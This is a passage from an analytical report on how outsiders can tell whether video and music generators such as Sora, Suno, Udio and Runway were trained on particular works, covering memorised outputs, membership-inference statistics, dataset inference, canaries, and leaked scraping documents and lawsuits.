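Early evidence came from models with small, public training sets. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) compared the outputs of four models with UCF-101, the collection of short action clips that all four were trained on. On a similarity scale where an exact copy scores 1 and an unrelated clip about 0.08, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.74. For three of the models, the clips compared were samples from the developers' websites and may not be typical. The paper also found that a standard measure of video quality gives copied clips better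 scores, because it measures how close clips are to real footage.

In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested larger models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M. They counted an output as memorised if any of its frames closely matched any frame of a training video. The share was about 20% for LaVie, 18% for ModelScope and 4% for each of two versions of VideoCrafter. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose the captions most likely to trigger copying. ModelScope also reproduced still pictures learned by the image model it was built on, so a familiar frame in a generated video may come from a photograph or a poster.

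Later results look more reassuring. In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted seven video models, including the closed systems Luma, Pika and Nova Reel, with 1,000 captions from WebVid. The average similarity to the training videos was between 0.22 and 0.25, compared with about 0.7 in an earlier test of image models. The researchers concluded that the video models were not copying at the level of pixels, but VideoCrafter2 sometimes added watermarks from its training videos.

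An average can also hide a few close copies. If 4% of clips scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.22, the average would still be about 0.25. The closed systems' low scores are even harder to interpret because outsiders don't know whether the developers used WebVid.

### Look-alikes from Sora

Investigators cannot search a closed system's training set, so they look for familiar works in its outputs. In 2025, Washington Post journalists made hundreds of clips with the first version of Sora. According to Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*, their requests, most of them simple, produced close look-alikes of the Netflix series "Wednesday", the game Minecraft and the animated logos of Warner Bros. and DreamWorks. Other clips carried the logos or watermarks of the National Basketball Association (NBA), TikTok and the streaming site Twitch. Windows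 Central describes an earlier TechCrunch report that found resemblances to Super Mario Bros. and Call of Duty.

Netflix and Twitch told the Post that they had no partnership to supply OpenAI with training material. OpenAI said that it trains on publicly available data "consistent with fair use" and has safeguards against replicating it. Joanna Materzynska, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Post that the model was mimicking its training data. She had co-authored a study that found YouTube material in more than 70% of the public video datasets commonly used in AI research. That makes YouTube a plausible source for the look-alikes, but the study covered research datasets, not OpenAI's.

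Sora 2 produced similar look-alikes, but with sound. Gizmodo reported that it generated scenes from the cartoon "Rick and Morty" with fairly accurate voices. When a user added OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the cartoon, he looked out of place. A model that had learned only a general drawing style should have drawn Altman about as well as the show's own characters, so the failure is weak evidence that Sora 2 had learned from the series itself.

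OpenAI added filters against such clips soon after the launch. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that its tests still produced an accurate recreation of Nintendo's Animal Crossing and a clip that looked and sounded like the cartoon "American Dad". 404 Media concludes that Sora 2 can make these clips only because the originals are in its training data. This is convincing for Animal Crossing, since a model could hardly guess a game's title screen from a description. 404 Media also calls the material stolen, but the clips contain no information about who supplied the footage or on what terms.

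### Melodies, tags and voices from Suno and Udio

In 2024, the composer Ed Newton-Rex tested whether Suno would set the lyrics of famous songs to their original tunes. He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies that license their training data. He gave Suno the lyrics and a general description of the style but no melody, so any match had to come from the model or from chance. Suno's version of the "Galileo" line from "Bohemian Rhapsody" was nearly identical to Queen's. Other matches were shorter, covering only the first five notes of "The Tracks of My Tears" and the first three of "The Winner Takes It All".

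These matches differ greatly in strength. If each note of a melody were equally likely to be any of the seven notes of a scale, the first three notes of a line would match the original by chance once in 343 lines, and the first five once in 16,807. A 50-line song would have about a 14% chance of at least one three-note match and about a 0.3% chance of at least one five-note match. Small steps and familiar patterns are common in real melodies, so accidental matches happen more often than this. The three-note match is therefore poor evidence by itself, while a long phrase with the same pitches and rhythm is hard to explain as luck.

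Newton-Rex, in *Yes… Udio's output resembles copyrighted music, too*, found that Udio, given lightly altered lyrics from ABBA's "Dancing Queen", sang "we can jive" on the same pitches as ABBA's "you can jive", with almost the same rhythm and harmony. A match in melody, rhythm and harmony together is less likely to be luck than a few matching notes. Lyrics that Udio wrote itself also included lines from "Yesterday" and "Hotel California". Copied words are weaker evidence of training on recordings, because lyrics are widely available as text and a separate language model may write them. At the time, Suno got its lyrics from OpenAI. A researcher later told Complete Music Update that copied lyrics appeared only when Suno's own lyric model, ReMi, was switched on.

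Some outputs contain sounds that nobody requested. Music producers often add a tag, a short spoken name or phrase, to identify their work. Newton-Rex describes a Suno song with what sounds like a tag for "Geo Beats", which was not in the lyrics. Another user asked for an instrumental track and got one with a voice saying "It's Yung Slim", over the same bass line as a song by the rapper Yung Slim. Coelho cites examples from the American record industry's trade association, including the tag "CashMoneyAP" and the singer Jason Derulo's habit of singing his own name. Tags may be especially easy for a model to memorise because a producer can put the same few seconds of sound on hundreds of tracks.

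Coelho's own study of Udio looked for music that resembled particular artists. Coelho prompted Udio with descriptions of their styles and got music close to William Basinski's decaying tape loops, and several clips with a falsetto much like Justin Vernon's, who records as Bon Iver. Another prompt produced patterns typical of the composer Philip Glass. Coelho does not claim that Udio copied any recording note for note.

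The study takes these resemblances as evidence that the artists' recordings were in the training data. But Coelho usually generated 5 to 10 clips per prompt, and sometimes needed 10 to 15 before a clear resemblance appeared. Most of the Bon Iver clips did not have Vernon's voice. Coelho judged the resemblance by ear and did not use a panel of listeners unaware of which artist to expect.

A later admission by Suno supports Newton-Rex's suspicion that it trained on commercial music. Dalla Riva's *Who Owns AI-Generated Music?* quotes an August 2024 court filing in which Suno said its tens of millions of training recordings "presumably included" recordings owned by the major labels. The filing does not confirm each of Newton-Rex's examples.

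### How strongly an output points to a source

A likelihood ratio makes it possible to compare such different kinds of evidence:

likelihood ratio = chance of the output if the work was used ÷ chance of the output if it was not

Multiplying the odds that the developer used the work by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Even a rare reproduction can be strong evidence that a work was in the training data. In a German case about six songs that Suno had undisputedly trained on, PPC Land reports that it took between 4 and 176 identical prompts to produce the disputed version of each song. In the hardest case, if a model that has learned the song reproduces a long stretch of its melody once in 176 attempts, and a model that has never encountered it does so once in a million (an assumed figure), a reproduction is about 5,700 times as likely from the model that learned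 the song. Even odds that a model learned the song would then become about 5,700 to 1.

Suppose that 20% of clips resemble an artist's general style if the artist's work was used in training, and 10% do if it was not, because other musicians work in the same style. A resembling clip is then twice as likely if the work was used, so it raises even odds that the work was used to only 2 to 1.

Repeated attempts make weak evidence weaker. If an investigator generates 15 clips and looks for at least one resemblance, the chance of success is about 96% if the artist's work was used and 79% if it was not, so the ratio between the two falls from 2 for a single clip to about 1.2. For the melody, the ratio stays at about 3,600 even after 176 attempts, because a chance match remains very unlikely. Investigators should therefore report every attempt, including failures.

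The table ranks the main kinds of output evidence, from strongest to weakest.

| Output | Strength | What it points to | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or producer tag | Usually very strong | Some recording from that source, but not which one | The mark appears in other material, or the prompt described it |
| Long melody, sung to its lyrics | Very strong, if the prompt did not supply the melody | The song, but not a particular recording of it | A cover version |
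| Distinctive voice | Moderate; stronger if several unusual features match | Recordings of that singer or a close imitator | Another singer with a similar voice |
| General style | Weak | The genre or period | Other artists in the same style |

The strength of the evidence depends on the claim. An NBA logo in its usual place on the screen is strong evidence that Sora's training data included some basketball broadcast, but almost no evidence that it included a particular game, because thousands of other broadcasts carry the same logo. Similarly, if the only recognisable element of a generated clip is the watermark of the website where a film-maker posted her film, the clip is little evidence that her film was in the training data.

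Investigators have to estimate the ratio's denominator, and have mostly relied on judgement. A better method is to use the same kind of prompt for songs released after training ended and count how often the outputs seem to match them. Statistical tests for individual works build on similar comparisons.

### Trailers, uploads, covers and licensed copies

Even when an output closely matches a work, the model may have learned from a different copy than the work's owner suspects. Sora could have learned what "Wednesday" looks like from trailers, reviews that show excerpts or fan uploads, even if OpenAI never copied an episode from Netflix. People often repost TikTok videos on other sites with the watermark still on them. Game footage is even easier to find because players upload and stream so much of it.

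Investigators can test some of these explanations. If a generated clip matches a scene that appears in an episode but in no trailer, trailers alone cannot explain the match, although a fan upload still could. In music, a cover version has the same melody and words as the original, so matching them does not show which recording the developer used. A producer tag or an odd noise from the original studio session would be better evidence, because a cover would normally lack it.

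A match can also come from a licensed copy. PetaPixel notes that OpenAI had an agreement with the stock library Shutterstock for some of Sora's training data. Stock libraries usually put watermarks on free previews and deliver clean files to paying customers, so a library's watermark in a generated clip would suggest that the training data included previews. It would not prove that the developer lacked permission, since an agreement might cover previews too.

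Licences have become a more likely explanation for matches between generated music and existing songs. When Newton-Rex tested Suno, the magazine Billboard had reported that the company had no licences from the three major label groups. In September 2026, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, Suno announced version 6 with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe among its partners. If version 6 reproduced a melody from Warner's catalogue, the match might reflect permitted use, and it would not show whether Suno had used the same recording without permission in an earlier version.

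An output can show that a developer used some copy of a work, but almost never how the developer obtained it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the German court found that Suno had taken its copies from YouTube by getting around a technical protection. Listening to the songs could not have established this. The judgment is not final.

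### When no copy appears

An investigator learns very little from failing to find a copy. If a song appears once in 176 attempts, ten attempts will miss it about 94% of the time. Those prompts also included the song's full lyrics, its title and a style. A musician with an instrumental piece has no lyrics to enter and would have to describe the piece in words that fit thousands of others.

Developers can also stop copies of a work from appearing in outputs while keeping the work in the training data. They can filter outputs, or remove duplicates so that the remaining copy is harder to reproduce. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes another method, which finds the most similar training item while the model is generating a clip and steers the result away from it. If a commercial service used this method,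 its outputs could look original because the developer had the training recordings available for comparison.

Outsiders also recognise mostly famous works. Newton-Rex could spot ABBA and Queen because he knew the songs, and systems are more likely to memorise hits because many copies, covers and excerpts of them are online. A generated track might reproduce an obscure band's melody without anyone noticing. "It's Yung Slim" is an exception because the voice says the artist's name. The published examples therefore give a distorted picture of whose work a system has used, and musicians with small audiences are the least likely to find evidence that theirs was included.

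Searching a known training set avoids part of this problem. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes an audit that compared a music model's outputs with its training recordings and rarely found unexpected copies. The paper treats its counts as lower bounds, because the audit examined only the matches that its search software flagged. Meta tested MusicGen by giving it the openings of training tracks and counting how often the continuation matched the original tokens. Outsiders cannot run either test on Suno or Udio without the companies' training recordings. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that few developers measure memorisation themselves, and name YuE as an exception among major music releases.

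## Statistical tests for whether a given work was in the training data

Few outputs copy a work closely enough for anyone to recognise it, so researchers also look for weaker traces. A video model may reproduce a film from its training data slightly more closely than a similar film it was not trained on, even if no viewer would notice the difference. Membership inference uses such differences to test statistically whether a given work was in a model's training data.

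### From a work to a decision

Suppose a film-maker wants to know whether a video service's developer trained on her short film, and she can see only the service's outputs. She has a public captioning model describe the film, enters the description as a prompt, and collects the clips that the service generates. Software then compares the clips with the film, usually through embeddings, and computes a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the test classifies the film as part of the training data.

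A low threshold catches more of the works a developer used, but it also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of unused works that the test wrongly reports as used. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that the test gives a random training item a higher score than a random unused item. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

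Accusing a developer of training on a particular work requires a test with a very low false-positive rate, which a high AUC does not guarantee. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) therefore recommends counting how many training items a test finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most of the earlier tests it examined did badly by this standard.

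### How VidLeaks tests a video

Wang and colleagues built their video test, VidLeaks, on two measurements. The first is how closely the generated frames match the film's keyframes, a small set of stills that software extracts from it. For each generated frame gᵢ, the test computes

match(gᵢ) = average of the K highest values of cos(gᵢ, f) over the film's keyframes f

using CLIP embeddings, and then averages the result over all generated frames. K is small, such as 3, because a model may retain only a few striking moments. Suppose a generated frame has similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to the five keyframes of a training film, and another has 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 to those of an unused film. The averages over all five keyframes are nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.56. The averages of the top three are 0.8 and 0.6.

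The second measurement is how stable the scene is when the investigator repeats the prompt. For each frame after the first, the test computes

Cᵢ = ½ × [cos(gᵢ, gᵢ₋₁) + cos(gᵢ, g₀)]

which is high if the frame resembles both the previous frame and the opening one. The investigator generates several clips from the same description and calculates

instability = average over i of the standard deviation of Cᵢ across the clips

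If C at some point in the scene is 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 in three clips, its standard deviation is about 0.01, compared with about 0.06 for values of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues expect lower instability for training videos, because a model that has retained a scene should develop it similarly each time.

How the investigator turns these measurements into a decision depends on what she already knows. With examples of both training videos and unused ones, she can train a small neural network to tell them apart. With unused videos only, she can express each measurement as a distance from what is normal for them:

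z = (film's value − average for unused videos) ÷ standard deviation for unused videos

She reverses the sign of the instability result and adds the two results. If she has only the film, she adds the keyframe score to 1 − instability, using roughly equal weights fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues tried all three versions on open models with documented training data. AnimateDiff adds motion to an image model, Mira was trained on video from the start, and InstructVideo was fine-tuned with a reward model. The table shows the AUC, followed by the share of training videos found at a 1% false-positive rate.

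| What the investigator has | AnimateDiff | Mira | InstructVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and unused examples | 93.46%; 49.58% | 87.45%; 12.00% | 98.04%; 45.00% |
| Unused examples only | 88.68%; 27.73% | 85.34%; 9.00% | 98.17%; 59.26% |
| Only the video in question | 82.92%; 12.60% | 77.66%; 5.10% | 97.01%; 62.28% |

The bottom row is the closest to the film-maker's position. The test has an AUC of 82.92% for AnimateDiff, but at a 1% false-positive rate it misses about seven of every eight training videos. Some of the second figures are also unstable. The top row uses only about 100 unused test videos per model, so a 1% false-positive rate means one video. This may be why the share found for InstructVideo rises as the investigator's knowledge falls.

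One person working alone could also do less than the bottom row suggests. Wang and colleagues scored hundreds of videos, ranked them and checked the ranking against which videos were known to be in the training data. A film-maker with one film gets only one score, perhaps 0.8, and cannot tell whether it is high. To set a threshold, she also needs scores for a few videos that were not used in training. Three were enough for an AUC of 88.66% on AnimateDiff.

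A more serious concern is that the training videos came from WebVid-10M and MiraData, while the unused ones came from a different collection, Panda-70M. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues trained a "blind" classifier, which is given the original videos but nothing generated by the model under test. If the two sets were alike, it should do no better than guessing. It reached an AUC of 68.39% on the videos for AnimateDiff, 75.27% for InstructVideo and 82.05% for Mira. For Mira, the blind classifier did better than VidLeaks did with only the video in question.

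Wang and colleagues reply that VidLeaks is weakest on Mira, where the collections differ most, so these differences cannot explain all of its success. This weakens the simplest version of the objection, but a model trained on WebVid may learn the general look of WebVid, as VideoCrafter2 did when it added watermarks to new scenes. Its outputs would then be closer to any WebVid clip, even one the developers had left out, than to a Panda-70M clip. The blind classifier cannot detect this effect because it does not use the outputs. A better experiment would be to train a model on a random half of WebVid and use the other half as the unused videos.

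Descriptions written by Gemini gave a higher AUC on AnimateDiff than the captions from the training data (93.46% against 89.06%). This helps film-makers, who do not have the developer's captions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original captions are too short to bring out what the model has retained. But the result is hard to interpret, because it might also occur if the test partly measures how well a model can imitate a collection's style from a detailed prompt.

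### Opposite results for music

*Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive figures for music. The researchers tested three open generators, AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Mustango. To audit one, they used the other two as shadow models, which are models with known training data used to calibrate a test. For each shadow model, they captioned about 1,000 tracks from its training data and about 1,000 unused tracks, then had the model generate a new track from each caption. They trained a small neural network to predict whether an original track was in the training data from the embeddings of that track and its generated counterpart.

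They then applied the network to the third generator. With the best of five embeddings, it was 98.6% accurate for Stable Audio Open, with a false-positive rate of 1.9% and a miss rate of 1.0%. It was 97.5% accurate for AudioLDM2 and 97.1% accurate for Mustango.

Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, could barely tell whether a single clip was in the training data, although they had far more access and could measure a model's internal errors on each clip. They compared the training and test portions of the models' own datasets. On AudioLDM2, their best AUC was 54.83%, and their most sensitive test found 3.49% of training clips at a 1% false-positive rate. On AudioGen, another open text-to-audio model, the best AUC was 55.34%. Only TANGO, whose developers trained it on just 46,000 clips, gave a clear signal,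 with an AUC of about 70%.

Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, tried two tests on MuseGAN, an older system that generates notes instead of audio, and these also did no better than guessing. When half of the pieces were training pieces, a test using the model's internals found 50.4% of them on average. A black-box test was right about 50% of the time. The researchers also trained a version on a tenth of the collection for ten times as long, to encourage memorisation, and the test with internal access then found about 11% of the training pieces. They describe this as even worse, but it is again what guessing would give, because the test flagged only a tenth of the pieces. The black-box method may have been a poor choice for music because it measured the plain distance between grids of notes, so a melody that starts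 one beat late can look entirely different.

The results for AudioLDM2 are the hardest to reconcile. Liu and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy using only the model's outputs. Proboszcz and colleagues had access to its internals, which should make a test stronger, but they did barely better than guessing. The two teams used different recordings and methods, but the most likely explanation for the gap is how Liu and colleagues obtained the tracks that were not used in training.

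The researchers generated the unused tracks by giving the captions of the training tracks to another music model, Jam, so that the two sets would match in genre and instruments. The unused tracks were therefore all synthetic, while the training tracks came from music collections. A network that had only learned to recognise Jam's audio would score almost perfectly. Nothing in the design prevents this, because the network receives the embeddings of both the original track and the generated one.

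Several details fit this explanation. The best embedding, DAC, captures low-level acoustic detail and averaged 97.7% accuracy across the three generators, while Music2Vec, which captures musical structure, averaged 78.3%. When AudioLDM2 was the target, ten training pairs were enough for 96.6% accuracy, which suggests a difference that is very easy to learn. Liu and colleagues also had Gemini rate, from 0 to 10, how closely tracks resembled their generated counterparts. Training tracks averaged 7.44 and Jam's tracks 6.94, a small gap for a test reported to separate them almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they built the unused set.

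A musician's own recording is not synthetic, so it will resemble the "used" examples whether or not anyone trained on it. The 1.9% false-positive rate applies to tracks made by Jam, and the rate for human recordings could be much higher. To check for this problem, Liu and colleagues could retrain the network on the original tracks without the generated ones. If it still scored 98%, the system under audit would contribute nothing to the result. They could also run the existing network on human recordings that the generator's developers did not use.

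Image researchers have met the same problem. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what share of a collection a developer used. For the one diffusion model in their study, the estimates were off by about 8 percentage points on average when the comparison set was real unused images, and by about 18 when it was synthetic. They tried to reduce the error by passing the real images through the encoder and decoder that had helped produce the synthetic ones, so that both sets would carry the same artifacts. This made little difference for four models that predict tokens, and it raised the diffusion model's average error to about 25 points. The diffusion result is discouraging for video and music, where many generators use diffusion.

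Tests on real recordings can also give misleading results. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied two models that take in audio and answer in text. On the speech collection LibriSpeech, the membership test reached an AUC of 93.8% for one model. But a simple classifier that did not use the models at all, only features such as pitch and loudness, told LibriSpeech's training and test recordings apart with an AUC of 99.8%. On two collections without such differences, the membership test's AUC was between 49% and 52%. These models do not generate sound, so the results may not apply to Suno or Udio, but they show that a high AUC can come entirely from the choice of recordings.

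### Pooling evidence from many works

A record label or a stock-footage library has thousands of works, so it can use many weak results together. Dataset inference pools the evidence over a collection to decide whether a developer trained on it. The investigator scores every work in the collection, scores an equal number of comparable works that the developer did not use, and tests whether the difference between the averages is too large to be chance. For two sets of n works with similar spread, the test statistic is roughly

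t = d × √(n ÷ 2)

where d is the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation. If neither set was in the training data, t exceeds about 2.33 only 1% of the time.

If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 55% corresponds to a d of about 0.18. With 20 works in each set, t is then about 0.6, which is not evidence of a difference. With 350, it is about 2.4. An AUC of 70% corresponds to a d of about 0.74, and 20 works are just enough for a significant result. These estimates are close to the numbers Proboszcz and colleagues needed, which were 20 clips for TANGO, 300 for AudioLDM2 and 900 for AudioGen.

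Most of these numbers are more than a single artist could supply, as Proboszcz and colleagues note. A band could cut 50 songs into 900 ten-second clips, but clips from the same song are alike, so the clips would count for far fewer than 900 independent works. The method also used the models' internal errors, which commercial services do not reveal.

Pooling evidence across works can succeed using only a model's outputs, at least for still images. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, reword an image's caption in several ways and measure how closely the resulting pictures resemble the original. On Stable Diffusion, with training and unused images matched for content, the AUC was about 66% for single images and above 95% for sets of 30.

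Pooling amplifies any difference between the two sets, whatever the cause. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which applied the method to language models, assumes that the suspected works and the unused ones come from the same distribution. Suppose a label compares its released songs with unreleased demos, and the released songs score slightly higher (d = 0.1) because they are better produced. With about 1,100 songs in each set, t will typically reach 2.33 even if the developer trained on none of them, and adding more songs would make the false accusation look more certain.

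Even careful matching may not prevent false positives. In an experiment described in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers randomly split one author's blog posts on related topics and trained a language model on one part. They still got false positives for the posts they had left out, which they attribute to a difference between the sets so small that blind classifiers could hardly detect it.

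### What a positive result is worth

Even if the error rates are correct, how likely a positive result is to be right depends on how many of the tested works the developer used. The best figures for music are a 1.9% false-positive rate and a 1.0% miss rate. If investigators test 10,000 songs at those rates and the developer used 5,000 of them, the test flags 4,950 of those and 95 of the others, so a positive result is right about 98% of the time. If the developer used only 100, the test flags 99 of those and 188 of the other 9,900, so a positive result is right about 34% of the time.

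The table repeats the calculation for other tests. The video row assumes an investigator who has only the video in question, and the last row uses the most sensitive test that Proboszcz and colleagues ran on AudioLDM2.

| Test | Used works it finds | False-positive rate | Positive result is right if half were used | Positive result is right if 1 in 100 were used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Stable Audio Open | 99.0% | 1.9% | 98% | 34% |
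| Wang and colleagues, AnimateDiff | 12.6% | 1% | 93% | 11% |
| Proboszcz and colleagues, AudioLDM2 | 3.49% | 1% | 78% | 3% |

If the music test's false-positive rate for human recordings were actually 20%, for example, the figures in the first row would fall to 83% and 5%.

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) argues that false alarms matter so much because most works that anyone could test were not in the training data. Whether that holds for a commercial generator depends on the work. Suno has told a court that it trained on tens of millions of recordings, so the chance that a chart hit was included may be well above one half before any test. For an amateur's film with 40 views, the chance may be below one in a hundred. An investigator should therefore state the starting odds and the reasons for them. In the best case in the table, a positive result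 multiplies those odds by about 52 (99.0 ÷ 1.9). That is useful support for other evidence, but much weaker than the evidence a long copied melody can provide.

### Why nobody can check the error rates on commercial systems

All of these error rates come from models whose training data the researchers knew, because counting false positives requires a list of works that the developer did not use. Wang and colleagues chose their three models for this reason and passed over newer ones whose developers had not disclosed their data. An outsider who wanted to find out whether a test works on Veo or Suno would therefore need the same information that the test is supposed to provide.

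Qi and colleagues tested their method on DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini without the companies' training lists, so they had to assume which images had been used. They treated images from LAION-2B, a public collection of web images, as the training set, and Flickr photographs from 2025 as the unused set. They matched the two sets for content so closely that a classifier could hardly tell them apart. But if Google had trained on only a third of those LAION images, the reported AUC would not measure how well the method separates used images from unused ones.

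Error rates from open models may not carry over to commercial ones either. Comparing TANGO with AudioLDM2 suggests that the signal fades as the training set grows, and commercial training sets are probably much larger. Google removes near-identical clips from Veo's data, which should weaken the signal further. If a prompt rewriter describes the lighthouse differently each time, the clips will also vary more, and the film will look as if it was not in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that small random changes to the guidance setting and the number of denoising steps barely reduced the AUC, but this does not show what a rewriter would do.

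*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger objection. For an accusation about one film, the relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the same developer's model, trained without that film, would still give it such a high score. Measuring this directly means retraining the model without the film, probably many times, which outsiders cannot do because they lack the data and the training method. Imitating the system with shadow models also takes a lot of computing time. Łapacz and colleagues put the training time for one shadow model of a mid-sized image generator at more than 1,500 hours on a high-end processor, and such tests typically use five.

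Investigators therefore use other works in place of the missing models. Works published after training ended were certainly not used, but they differ from earlier ones in subject and style. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a classifier can often separate the two sets by recency alone. Works from the weeks just before and after the cut-off are more alike, but then the test covers only those weeks, and the developer may have collected that type of material much earlier.

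Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts can wrongly suggest that the work was in the training data, even if the creator knows that nobody else had the drafts. Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate the problem. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A language model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Similarly, a video model trained on trailers and fan clips may produce output closer to a finished film than to its unreleased rough cut, even if the film was never in the training data.

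Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often wrongly flag items that closely resemble training items but were not used in training. They describe how a developer could challenge an auditor's positive result in court by listing similar items that the same test wrongly flags. For a song, these could be live versions, remixes and covers.

### What a valid test of a commercial system would require

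The soundest method starts before publication. Zhang and colleagues recommend that creators add a randomly chosen marker, called a canary, to their work. Suppose a musician writes down 1,000 short nonsense phrases, picks one at random and has a singer murmur it in every track she releases. Years later, she prompts a music service for songs like hers and ranks all 1,000 phrases by how closely the outputs match them. If no trace of her tracks reached the model, the chosen phrase is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so

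false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

when she accepts a rank in the top k of N phrases. A place in the top 10 of 1,000 gives a rate of at most 1%, and she does not need to know anything about the model or its data.

The phrase has to be random, and it must not spread on its own, because a model could learn it from fans who quote it. Zhang and colleagues developed the argument mainly with text, and a murmured phrase may be too faint for a music model to retain. Repeating it across many tracks should help, as it seems to have done for producers' tags. A low rank would show very little, since the model may have failed to learn the phrase. Watermarking, in which creators embed a hidden statistical pattern throughout their work, rests on the same principle. Neither method helps with works that are already online.

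For those works, the creator can look for visible copying, which Zhang and colleagues also accept as sound evidence, or run a membership test with much stricter controls than published tests have used. The comparison works would have to be real recordings or films from the same sources and years as the suspected works, and known to be absent from the training data. The investigator would fix the captions, the number of generations and the threshold before seeing any results. A blind classifier should fail to separate the two sets, though this would not prove that they are alike.

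The investigator should also run the whole test on a second model that did not train on any of the works. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses such a "blind" model to audit systems that analyse tables, and counts only the accuracy above what the test achieves on the blind model. The same check can easily be done for music. Stability AI has published the list of recordings used to train Stable Audio Open, so a singer who is not on that list could test her songs on that model as well as on Suno. If both models gave her songs higher scores than the comparison songs, the cause would probably be the songs themselves rather than Suno's training.

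If a test flags none of n unused works, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 unused works with no errors. At five clips per work and $3.20 per clip on Veo 3.1, that would cost about $4,800. A film studio could easily afford this, but finding 300 comparable films that Google certainly did not use would be much harder.

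Developers could solve that problem by setting aside a random part of each collection before training and keeping it available for tests, as Proboszcz and colleagues ask them to do. Outsiders could then measure the false-positive rate on works that differ from the training data only by chance. They would still have to trust the developer's account of what it had set aside, unless an auditor with access to the training data could confirm it.

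## What leaks, scraped datasets and lawsuits have revealed

Outsiders have also learned about training data without testing a model. Employees have leaked documents, a journalist has searched datasets that AI researchers share, and record labels that sued for copyright infringement have gained access to developers' training data through the courts. These sources have provided more specific facts than any statistical test, but mostly about what a developer collected, and it is harder to establish what went into the finished model.

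### The Runway and Nvidia leaks

In June 2024, shortly after Runway released its Gen-3 video model, TechCrunch asked co-founder Anastasis Germanidis where the training data came from. He mentioned "curated, internal datasets" but gave no specifics. A former employee then leaked an internal spreadsheet. According to 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission*, the spreadsheet documented a company-wide effort to collect YouTube videos and pirated films.

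VentureBeat's *Runway faces backlash after report of copying AI video training data* names The New Yorker, VICE News, Pixar, Disney, Netflix and Sony among the channels listed. Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on ‘thousands’ of YouTube videos* describes a separate sheet, titled "Non-YouTube Source", whose 14 links included an unauthorised archive of Studio Ghibli films and several piracy sites. PC Gamer's *A leaked document indicates Runway's Gen-3 AI video generation tool* reports that other sheets had search terms such as "beach" and "rain" with employees' names beside them.

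The spreadsheet is good evidence that Runway's staff went looking for this material, but weaker evidence that Gen-3 was trained on it. As PC Gamer notes, 404 Media could not verify that Runway had trained the model on every video listed. Staff could have listed a channel and never downloaded it, or a quality filter could have discarded its clips. 404 Media also prompted Runway's generator with the names of YouTubers on the list and got close look-alikes. That makes it more likely that Runway trained on those YouTubers' channels, although popular YouTubers also appear in interviews and other people's videos, which could have been the source instead.

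The second leak, from the chipmaker Nvidia, was larger. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* draws on emails, chat messages and other documents about a video model called Cosmos. A former employee said that Nvidia asked staff to download videos in bulk from YouTube, Netflix and elsewhere. TechSpot reports that 20 to 30 virtual machines downloaded about 80 years of video every day. According to Willison (2024), Nvidia used the free program yt-dlp and kept changing the internet addresses its requests came from.

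When Nvidia employees asked whether using YouTube videos and academic datasets was legal, managers told them they had clearance from the highest levels of the company. Nvidia told 404 Media that it was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright law", which defended the practice without confirming the use of any particular video. Nvidia had not yet released Cosmos, so its engineers could still have dropped whole sources before the final training run.

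Creators have still used the leak in court. Cole's *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation* (2024) reports that within two weeks a YouTube creator, David Millette, sued Nvidia for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) describes a later suit by the owners of three YouTube channels, who cite the leaked messages to support their claims. The owners' claims about Cosmos remain allegations unless Nvidia admits them or a court finds them proved.

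### Tracing a YouTube video to a company

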